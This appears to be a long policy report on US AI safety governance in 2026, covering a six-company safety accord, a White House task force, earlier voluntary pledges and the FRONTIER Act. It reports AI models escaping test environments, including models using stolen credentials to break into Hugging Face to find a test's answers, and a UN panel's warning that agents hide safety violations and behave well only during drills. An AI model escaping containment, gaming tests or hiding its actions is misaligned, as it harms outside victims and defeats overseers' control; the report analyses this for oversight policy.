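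The signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists others who attended the meeting but did not sign, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and two executives of Palantir. None of them seems to have explained why. Microsoft's failure to sign is the oddest, since in May it had agreed to let CAISI test its models.

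### The four layers

Each company commits to what the text calls "four layers of controls and audits", most of which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from getting into technical systems in unintended ways.
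2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord's language on unintended access came after the summer's break-ins. By then, Anthropic had reported a fourth case and Meta had also disclosed an escape, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

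### A model that leaves its test environment

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models began with an internal hacking evaluation called ExploitGym. The models used stolen or compromised credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems in search of the test's answers, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

Suppose the same thing happens during the water-plant evaluation. The model is supposed to attack a simulated plant on an isolated network. It finds a gap in the isolation, reaches the internet, and uses a leaked password to log in to a real utility's computer and look for a manual for the control system.

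Under the first layer, the developer would block outgoing connections, record every command and use software to stop the run if the model contacts an unknown address. Any one of these measures could have prevented the break-in or cut it short.

The internal team's job is to test those measures beforehand. It could run a harmless program that tries to leave the test network and time how long anyone takes to notice. If nobody notices for two days, the team gets the alarm repaired before the real evaluation starts.

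The outside auditor could repeat the drill and compare the results with the team's records. That would catch a broken alarm but might not show that an alarm was missing. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If the developer never planned to monitor that part of the network, an auditor could truthfully report that every control was working. The AI RMF has the same weakness, since a hospital that follows it chooses its own risk tolerance.

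The board committee matters most when staff know about a problem and management doesn't want to hear about it. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A working board committee would have given those warnings a second route to people who could act on them. But the Accord doesn't give the committee power to stop a test or delay a release. Independence may also be hard to achieve at a company like Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who oppose him.

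None of the layers requires the developer to tell the water utility about the break-in, so the utility may not know to change the password. This is a large gap because the companies have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

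### What the text lacks

The Accord has no common test method. One company might hire an auditor to attack its test network for a month, another might pay for a review of its written policies, and both could say they had kept the promise. The companies may agree on a method at their regular meetings, but they have set no date for one.

Business Standard points out that the accord also has no government-named auditor. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* adds that the text sets no qualifications for auditors and no rules on their independence, so each company can hire any auditor it likes at any fee.

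An audit can still be credible when the company pays for it. Companies listed on American stock exchanges also choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. But those auditors have to follow common standards and publish an opinion, federal rules limit what other business they can do with the client, and a federally supervised board inspects their work. These requirements are a large part of why investors trust financial audits, and the Accord borrows the idea of an audit without them.

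Companies also have no duty to publish the results. If the auditor found that the alarm on the water-plant test had been broken for six months, the company could share the report only with its board. It would be reasonable to withhold the details of how a model escaped, but not the auditor's name or overall conclusion.

Finally, the Accord has no penalty and no agency to supervise it. Trump called it "morally binding."

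The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, may still be able to enforce the pledges, because it can act against companies that deceive their customers. That might include a company that advertises independent audits but never commissions one. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts this as a strength of the Accord, because the government gets some power over companies that break their pledges and doesn't have to write a regulation first.

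This route is narrow, though, because it depends on a promise specific enough to be false. A lawyer would struggle to prove that a company's controls weren't "robust". The FTC would probably have a better case over a concrete claim, such as a company saying it had hired an auditor when it hadn't. Companies could also make vaguer promises in future.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The other initial members were FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and to chief of staff Susie Wiles.

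Trump said the task force followed from the Accord, but at its launch nothing the administration had released gave it a role in enforcing the pledge, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, pointed out that CISA was also missing from the task force. If a model broke into a water plant, the plant would presumably report it to CISA first.

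The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the report will cover three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual uses, and the control and accountability of models. A model's escape from a test environment falls under the first and third.

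Two days later Clayton said Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force was considering mandatory incident reporting. As a reason, Clayton cited 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted to the State Department during testing. Clayton also said, "If your product does that, you are responsible," rejecting the idea that a model's autonomy excuses its developer.

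This is firmer than anything in the Accord, but enforcement requires a law. The task force can recommend mandatory reporting, but Congress or an agency that already has authority over the subject would have to impose it.

### Who gets the liability relief?

On November 12 the task force advised government agencies to be more lenient with companies after cyber incidents. Accounts differ on which companies it meant.

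| Account | Who would get relief |
|---|---|
| The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, relaying Bloomberg | AI companies, to encourage them to report serious incidents |
| LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) | AI companies whose models carry out attacks |
| Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* | Companies that suffer attacks because AI overwhelmed their defenses |
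| CNA | Operators of critical infrastructure, who could report attacks without fear of legal consequences |

In the water-plant case, the first two versions would protect the developer whose model broke in, while the last two would protect the utility, whose password policy had once been reasonable.

The accounts that favor the utility are probably closer to the truth. Geller quotes a statement about organizations that had "reasonable protections in place" until recently, which describes victims. CNA's version also comes from an official statement, whereas Bloomberg's came from an unnamed official describing a closed meeting. But the task force may have discussed both kinds of relief, and it was working on reporting rules for AI developers at the same meeting.

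Bloomberg's source said that agencies should limit liability for 12 months, with a possible extension. There is a decent argument for limiting even developers' liability. A company that expects a lawsuit whenever it admits a problem will admit fewer of them, and other developers can't fix a flaw they haven't heard about. But relief without a duty to report would protect developers while leaving disclosure up to them. It would be better to protect only those that reported within a few days and warned the victim.

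The recommendation is also somewhat inconsistent with officials' earlier positions. A month earlier, the same task force had warned developers that they must report and fix security incidents or face unspecified consequences. Days after the signing, the FTC had begun preparing for legal action over unsafe AI products.

### The December deadlines

The Accord set no dates. On December 3, task force officials met with representatives of the six signatories and agreed on some dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). SpaceX now represented Musk's AI business. Nvidia also took part, although Huang had resigned as its chief executive after signing the Accord.

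| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for the internal controls |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet and review compliance |

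Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgment that the meeting "adds heft" to the pledge. This seems right, since a company will clearly have met or missed the January 1 deadline for having an auditor. The dates might also make an FTC case easier to bring.

The order of the steps is strange, however, because the auditors will arrive up to a month before the companies have minimum standards and will have little to audit against at first. An early start could be useful if the auditors help write the standards, but they would then be checking their own work. The companies set no date for a first audit report, and they promised only to "aim" for the board meeting, although it is the easiest item on the list to arrange.

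### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

All six signatories had signed similar documents before. In July 2023, President Biden secured commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* describes a meeting there with four of these companies two months earlier. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and Palantir, followed in September 2023, and Apple joined in 2024.

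The companies that signed in 2023 made eight promises. They agreed to have insiders and outsiders test models before release, share information about risks, protect the weights of unreleased models, and let outsiders report flaws. They also agreed to label AI-generated content, publish each major model's abilities and limits, research risks to society, and build AI that helps with large social problems.

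In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list later grew to 20. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each company also committed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

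| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7, later 16 | 16, later 20 | 6 |
| Outsiders' role | Test the models | Help to assess risk where appropriate | Audit the company's controls |
| Limit on risk | None | Thresholds that each company sets | None |
| Must publish | Abilities and limits of major new models | Safety framework | Nothing |
| Board oversight | None | Internal accountability, without a required committee | Independent committee |

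The Accord is therefore stronger than the earlier pledges on auditing and board oversight, but weaker on thresholds and publication. In the water-plant case, a company that kept its Seoul promise would have had to decide in advance how much hacking ability was too much, and to publish that limit. Under the Accord, it has to show an auditor that its alarms work. These requirements complement each other, and the Accord does not cancel the earlier pledges.

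Biden and Trump also had different plans for what would follow the pledges. White House (2023) called the second round of commitments a "bridge to government action", and Biden signed Executive Order 14110 the following month. The Accord says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI.

Companies are still making new pledges. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (December 4, 2026), LaCasse reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments to "human-centred" AI that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. Microsoft's signature suggests that the company doesn't object to voluntary pledges in general.

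### Did the companies keep the earlier promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, is the most direct test of whether companies kept the eight promises of 2023. It scores the 16 signatories' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on those promises.

OpenAI got the highest score, 83 percent, while the average was a little over 50 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

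The researchers could score only public evidence, so a company that protected its weights well but didn't discuss its security could still score zero. The promises were also vague, and another team could have written a stricter or more lenient rubric. Many of the companies were already testing their models in 2023, and the scores don't show what they would have done without the pledge.

OpenAI had the best score but also had one of the worst known model escapes a year later, which is a further reason for caution about the scores. The 2023 promises mainly covered models that were ready for release and hardly covered containing models during tests, so a high score was never good evidence that OpenAI could contain its models.

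The Seoul promise is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 of the 20 signatories with published frontier safety policies. This count doesn't distinguish vague frameworks from strict ones, or show whether a company would cancel a model that crossed its threshold.

Both records suggest that companies tend to keep promises that are easy to keep and visible, and that outsiders have trouble telling whether they kept the rest. The Accord's outside auditors could help, because they would see things that Wang and colleagues could not. But unless the auditors' findings are published, only the company and its board would benefit from them.

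### Would the layers prevent the next escape?

Trump compared the Accord to a constitution and praised the industry's "self-policing". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. One important reason the Accord appeals to the administration is that it doesn't slow anyone down. Trump has rejected calls for a pause, saying the United States must stay ahead of China. Huang argued that because "safety is how trust is earned", it doesn't conflict with innovation.

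The Cato Institute argues that audits can find a flaw in a company's process before anyone gets hurt, and that companies can change their controls as models change, without waiting for a government license. It also argues that if something does go wrong, the audit record would help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident. The water utility's lawyers, for example, could ask for the drill results and see whether the developer had known about the broken alarm.

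Amodei and Zuckerberg both signed the Accord, but Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", and Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards.

Internal checks, auditors and directors are a sensible remedy if models escape because companies know how to contain them but sometimes fail to do it. The reported warnings at OpenAI fit this explanation. But if nobody yet knows which controls will hold against a very capable model, an auditor can only confirm that a company is operating its controls carefully, not that they are adequate.

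A United Nations scientific panel on AI leans toward the second view. It warned in the autumn that current training can lead agents to knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did, and that safeguards may fail once agents understand them well enough to plan around them. For instance, a model that recognized the internal team's drill might behave well until the drill ended.

The two explanations probably apply to different incidents. Stolen passwords and open internet connections are ordinary security problems, so the Accord could prevent many escapes like those in 2026. It offers less protection against a model that actively tries to defeat its controls, a problem that only the first layer addresses.

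Cato also worries that a new developer that never signed has no obligations under the Accord, and that smaller companies may have to follow practices they had no part in writing. Clayton said in November that more companies could join, according to Bloomberg's unnamed source. Officials haven't explained whether a clean audit protects a signatory from legal action, or whether a bad one could lead to export controls like those the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June.

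### What to look for by February 2027

Hiring an auditor takes only a contract, so most of the signatories will probably meet the December deadline. The details will be more informative than the fact:

- **The auditors' names.** A company that won't name its auditor by early January gives outsiders no way to check whether the firm has the right skills, or whether it depends on the company for other work.
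- **The auditors' access.** An auditor that can run its own drills on test networks can find much more than one that only reads policies and interviews staff.
- **The minimum standards.** If the six companies publish one common text by January 31, outsiders can compare them and a private standards body could take the text over. Six private documents would allow neither.
- **The board committees.** A company could easily publish the members' names, the date of the first meeting and whether the committee can stop a release.
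- **The next escape.** If a developer warns the victim within days and its auditor examines what failed, the layers are doing something. Another disclosure that comes months late, or only after an outsider finds the break-in, would be strong evidence that they aren't.

The task force's recommendations are due at about the same time. Its 120-day deadline falls on February 1 if counted from Trump's announcement, or February 12 if counted from the charter. A recommendation for mandatory incident reporting would address the Accord's most serious gap.

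## Bills in Congress to put AI safety standards into law

Congress has passed no major law on AI safety standards since the 2020 act that ordered the AI RMF. Members have introduced bills to write the government's testing center into law and, more recently, to require the largest developers to follow some safety practices. None of these bills had become law by early December 2026.

### The Future of AI Innovation Act

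Senator Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) on April 18, 2024, with support from both parties. The bill would have established AISI, then a few months old, in law and required it to develop voluntary guidelines, benchmarks, evaluations and documentation standards, according to a Senate summary that the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024) reprinted. The bill would not have given AISI any power over companies.

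The committee scheduled a vote on the bill for May and then pulled it, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). It approved the bill by voice vote on July 31, just before the August recess. Cantwell formally reported it to the Senate 20 weeks later, and the Senate put it on the calendar on December 18, according to The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*. The Senate never voted on the bill, which expired when that Congress ended 16 days later. A House bill with a similar aim, H.R. 9497, also expired.

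Lack of time is the best-supported explanation. In August 2024, Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) called passage unlikely in an election year and described attaching AI provisions to a must-pass bill in December as the best chance. Nobody did so. Open hostility explains less, because Republicans had sponsored the bill and technology companies had lobbied for it. Chuck Schumer, who controlled the Senate's schedule as majority leader, was also a sponsor. The bill seems to have had many supporters but none who made it a priority. After the November election, Republicans also had less reason to hurry, since Trump had promised to repeal the order that led to AISI.

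### Making CAISI permanent

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, announced plans in January 2026 to put CAISI into law. On June 4, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft's CAISI provisions came from a new version of the Senate bill, which has not become law either.

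Under the draft, CAISI would have written voluntary guidelines and evaluated American and foreign AI systems. The draft authorized $100 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, but Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate bill. The Commerce Secretary would have appointed the director, so the draft might not have prevented a removal like Collin Burns's.

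The draft also told CAISI to license the private organizations that would audit the largest developers. This would have been its first regulatory power.

The draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill. Its drafters therefore split it into 11 bills, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The House Science Committee approved those in its jurisdiction in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte said. Press accounts don't identify which bill contains the CAISI provisions, but it probably went to the Science Committee because that committee oversees NIST.

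The safety rules for large developers went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It gives the job of licensing auditors to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and its official summary doesn't mention CAISI. If Congress passed both bills, the Under Secretary would have the authority but not the testers, who would be at CAISI. A decent argument for this separation is that developers give CAISI unreleased models voluntarily and might stop if the same office could use the results against them. But the Under Secretary would need people who understand the tests, and most of the government's civilian experts on them work at CAISI.

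### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Three Republicans and three Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives as H.R. 9925 on July 23. The bill has three tiers, and each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
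| Large | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an outside audit every year; register with the government |
| Very large | The same, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed organization to assess safeguards at least every six months |

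*Congress moves at tech pace* puts the top tier at roughly five companies.

This bill's threshold of 10^26 operations comes from Biden's 2023 order, but the bill lets the Under Secretary raise it and not lower it. Congress would have to pass a new law to cover dangerous models trained with less computation.

If a developer's model escaped from the simulated water plant and logged in to a real utility, as in the Accord example, the developer would have 72 hours to report it to the Under Secretary. This applies only if the incident counts as "loss of control", a term the bill doesn't define. If the break-in posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Even then, it would have no duty to warn the utility. The public would get only anonymized totals, in a yearly report to Congress starting in 2028.

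Within 180 days, the Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for the safety frameworks. Each framework would have to explain how the developer incorporates "widely-accepted" national, international and industry practices. This requirement could give the AI RMF and private standards some legal force. AISI's guideline on misuse would be less likely to gain such force, since NIST never finished it.

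### The auditors and their yardstick

A very large developer could hire only auditors licensed by the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary would check each auditor's independence and methods before licensing it, and could revoke the license if models the auditor approved turned out to be unsafe. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each assessment within 30 days. The Accord has none of these requirements.

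The auditors would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or crime unsupervised, or evading control.

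This improves on the AI RMF, which lets each organization set its own risk tolerance, but the test could be very lenient. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage to water systems, an expected loss of $10 million a year. If the model is worth $1 billion a year to its users, it passes easily. On a simple calculation, it would keep passing until the annual chance of disaster reached 1 in 100, which many people would consider intolerable whatever the benefits.

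The bill also has a weakness that matters given how earlier federal efforts ended. The duty to hire a licensed auditor begins only a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an auditor that can take on a client, so an administration that disliked the law could prevent this duty from taking effect by licensing nobody. The annual audits for large developers would still go ahead because they have a fixed start date, but they check only whether a company follows its own framework.

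Other parts of the bill are harder to neglect. A developer that breaks the reporting rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. Both the federal attorney general and state attorneys general could sue. The *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office had defended this arrangement in June because it means the federal government "isn't a single point of failure".

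The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model, or its development, on a written finding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding, with a hearing and a right to go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. Anthropic had no comparable procedure in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls against its models. LawAI, a legal research group, commented that using powers never designed for frontier AI, without due process for the company, was a serious problem that Congress should fix. The bill might not fix it completely, because officials could still invoke export controls on other grounds.

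### Why federal standards come with preemption

Republicans have made preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, a condition of their support for these standards. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept it before Trahan agreed. Trahan attributed her decision to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos.

Attempts to preempt state AI laws without setting federal safety rules had failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters then tried to put preemption into the defense bill for fiscal 2026 and failed again, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. The White House and much of the industry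 would oppose safety rules without preemption, so supporters of preemption and supporters of safety rules each had something the other needed.

The industry wants one set of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, on the group's own assumptions. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argues that inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most. This is a reasonable complaint about state AI laws in general, but it has little to do with frontier safety laws, whose heaviest duties fall on some of the world's richest companies.

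Opponents want to keep the states free to act because Congress rarely does. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, rejected the June draft over preemption, and that the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". In a letter, 203 state lawmakers warned that companies would use the preemption provision in court to challenge other state laws. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who signed the letter, later criticized the proposed freeze, calling three years "a lifetime in AI".

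The June draft would have imposed a three-year block on state laws about how companies develop AI models. The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, narrowed this provision. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still regulate the people and businesses that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. But the official summary lists no expiry date. It also describes the provision as aimed at laws that California, New York and Illinois already have, which seems inconsistent with limiting it to "new" obligations.

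The federal bill would be stricter than the state laws on at least one point, its penalties. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, noted that the three state laws cap liability at $1 million to $3 million, while the June draft allowed up to $1 million per violation per day. The July bill kept that figure, so a developer that hid one incident for 30 days could owe $30 million.

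These changes won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized the draft. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

### Trahan's floor

On November 19, after the elections, Trahan released a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", which means the federal law would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones. Politico reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead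 without him. Trahan had not published the full text by November 29.

The disagreement is over the main term of the original bargain, in which the industry hoped to escape differing state rules in return for accepting audits. Under a floor, a company could still face a different set of stricter rules in every state, and Trahan's critics on the left would get almost everything they asked for.

A floor also requires someone to decide whether the state or federal law is more protective. Fiefia's own bill in Utah, HB 286, was weaker than the July version of the FRONTIER Act on incident reporting, because it would have given developers 15 days to report instead of 72 hours. But it was stronger on whistleblowers, because it would have let them sue and the July bill did not. A court could compare the two laws provision by provision, and the developer might then have to follow a mixture of both.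 Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that HB 286 died in the Utah Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", and Fiefia plans to bring it back.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers on November 3, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. From January, Trahan could pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, Democrats would need four Republican votes.

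Trump is the larger obstacle. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. The White House has asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", so Trump might have accepted some audits in exchange for strong preemption of state laws. A federal floor, which lets states set stricter rules, makes the bill easier to pass in a Democratic House but gives him less reason to sign it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan laws but describes their scope and timing as uncertain under divided government.

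Congress has little time left to pass the current FRONTIER Act. If it doesn't do so by early January, the bill will expire, as the 2024 Senate bill did, and its sponsors will have to start again. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists no action since the bill was referred to two committees on the day it was introduced. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a combined package ready for a floor vote in December, but no hearing seems to have taken place.

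Democrats also disagree about who should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on it, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. The June draft, which involved eight committees, had already run into this problem.

In November members of both parties formed a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its chairs are the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, and more than two dozen members have joined. They plan to help write and advance AI bills. They also plan to use their contacts in industry and intelligence to find out why an AI system malfunctioned or was compromised, and to advise Congress on how to respond. A caucus is an informal group without subpoena power, so companies could decline to answer its questions.

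Some Democrats want much more than audits. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 and S. 5493) would pause the development of models above 10^25 operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules in place. That threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. Both versions are in committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

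The annual defense bill is the most promising vehicle left in 2026 for AI safety standards, since Congress passes one nearly every year and used it to enact the 2020 AI law. But the AI provisions lawmakers were circulating for the fiscal 2027 bill in late November would restrict chip exports to China. House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions to the final text, which Congress had not yet settled at the start of December. No comparable push to add safety standards for AI models has become public.

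## Why the processes stalled

No single cause accounts for all six efforts, which differ in their legal basis, their leadership and the way they stalled.

| Effort | Legal basis | Lead body | Opposition | What it produced | Kind of stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | Act of Congress, 2020 | NIST | White House, over references to diversity, misinformation and climate change | Version 1.0 and the generative AI profile | Revision unfinished |
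| AISI's guidelines | Executive order, 2023 | AISI | Republicans; makers of open models wanted changes | Two drafts of the misuse guideline; public tests of two models | Order revoked; guideline unfinished |
| CAISI's model reports | No statute; a Commerce Department decision | CAISI | White House officials, according to unnamed sources | More than 40 evaluations, a handful of them public | Results withheld |
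| Testing before release | Executive order, June 2026 | NSA, with the Treasury and CISA | David Sacks; reportedly also Musk and Zuckerberg, which Musk and Meta deny | A finished framework; Gold Eagle | Framework withheld |
| The Accord | None | The six signatories | No open opponent | One page of promises, and later some deadlines | No basis in law |
| Bills in Congress | Would create one | Committees of both chambers | Unions, state lawmakers and some Democrats, over preemption | Bills approved in committee, none enacted | No basis in law |

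The Accord is the most debatable entry because it is less than ten weeks old and its first deadlines fall at the end of December. Of the 2026 bills, the one that would put CAISI into law has made the most visible progress. The House Science Committee approved it on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### Revocable orders

AISI's guidelines fit this explanation best, because one signature ended the instructions behind them. In MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, Representative Obernolte, who sponsored the CAISI bill, made the more general complaint that it is "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency".

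The revocation of executive orders doesn't explain every stall. The AI RMF rests on an act of Congress, yet its revision has still made no progress for more than 16 months. The June 2026 order is still in force, but its framework remains secret.

Deadlines seem to predict the outcomes better than the type of legal document does. NIST finished its 2019 standards plan a day early and the AI RMF less than four weeks late, and agencies finished the June 2026 framework on time. But nobody set a deadline for the revised AI RMF or ordered officials to publish the framework or CAISI's results on American models, and none of the three has been published. The misuse guideline is an exception, because NIST had a deadline for it but produced only a draft.

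If this pattern holds, a law that made CAISI permanent would protect the center's existence more than its output, unless the law also specified what the center must publish and when.

### Money and staff

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press put this at about one-eighth of the budget of CAISI's UK counterpart, the AI Security Institute, which says it gets £66 million (about $88 million) a year. Transformer gives a smaller ratio, nearly six to one, because it counts a federal loan that brings CAISI's funding to about $15 million this year.

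IFP, a think tank, calculated in May 2026 that a minimal version of the center would cost $26 million a year and that $84 million would cover all its tasks under the AI Action Plan. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a larger center with its own secure computing facilities. Obernolte thinks the right figure is close to $100 million, but his bill provides $20 million because a House rule stops committees from exceeding a ceiling that appropriators set.

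| Funding | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| CAISI's appropriation, fiscal 2024 to 2026 | $10 million |
| CAISI with this year's share of the loan | About $15 million |
| Obernolte's bill | $20 million |
| White House request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimates | $26 million (minimal), $84 million (full) |
| FAS's estimate | $67–155 million, plus setup costs |
| UK institute | About $88 million |

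The White House request looks close to adequate by IFP's lower estimate, but NIST prepared it before Anthropic and OpenAI released Mythos and GPT-5.5.

The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff. Transformer put the institute's headcount at over three times CAISI's, which suggests CAISI has a few dozen people. According to the careers page on NIST's website in autumn 2026 or later, the center's cyber team was not hiring, although hacking had been the government's main worry about AI all year. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector. Most of the research scientists in NIST's request would earn between $144,000 and $169,000. The UK institute pays up to £145,000 (about $195,000), according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026),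 and some of its staff still gave up pay packages worth millions to work there.

NIST as a whole has been shrinking. *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026), which used federal personnel data, reported that the agency lost 17 percent of its staff in 2025, with more than 700 people leaving. The Information Technology Laboratory, which has its own AI program, lost about 89 employees, almost a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left in early 2026, according to *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (CyberScoop, 2026). Congress cut NIST's laboratory funding slightly, from $857 million in fiscal 2025 to $844 million in 2026. The White House then requested only $729 million for 2027, and a House draft offered $725 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026).

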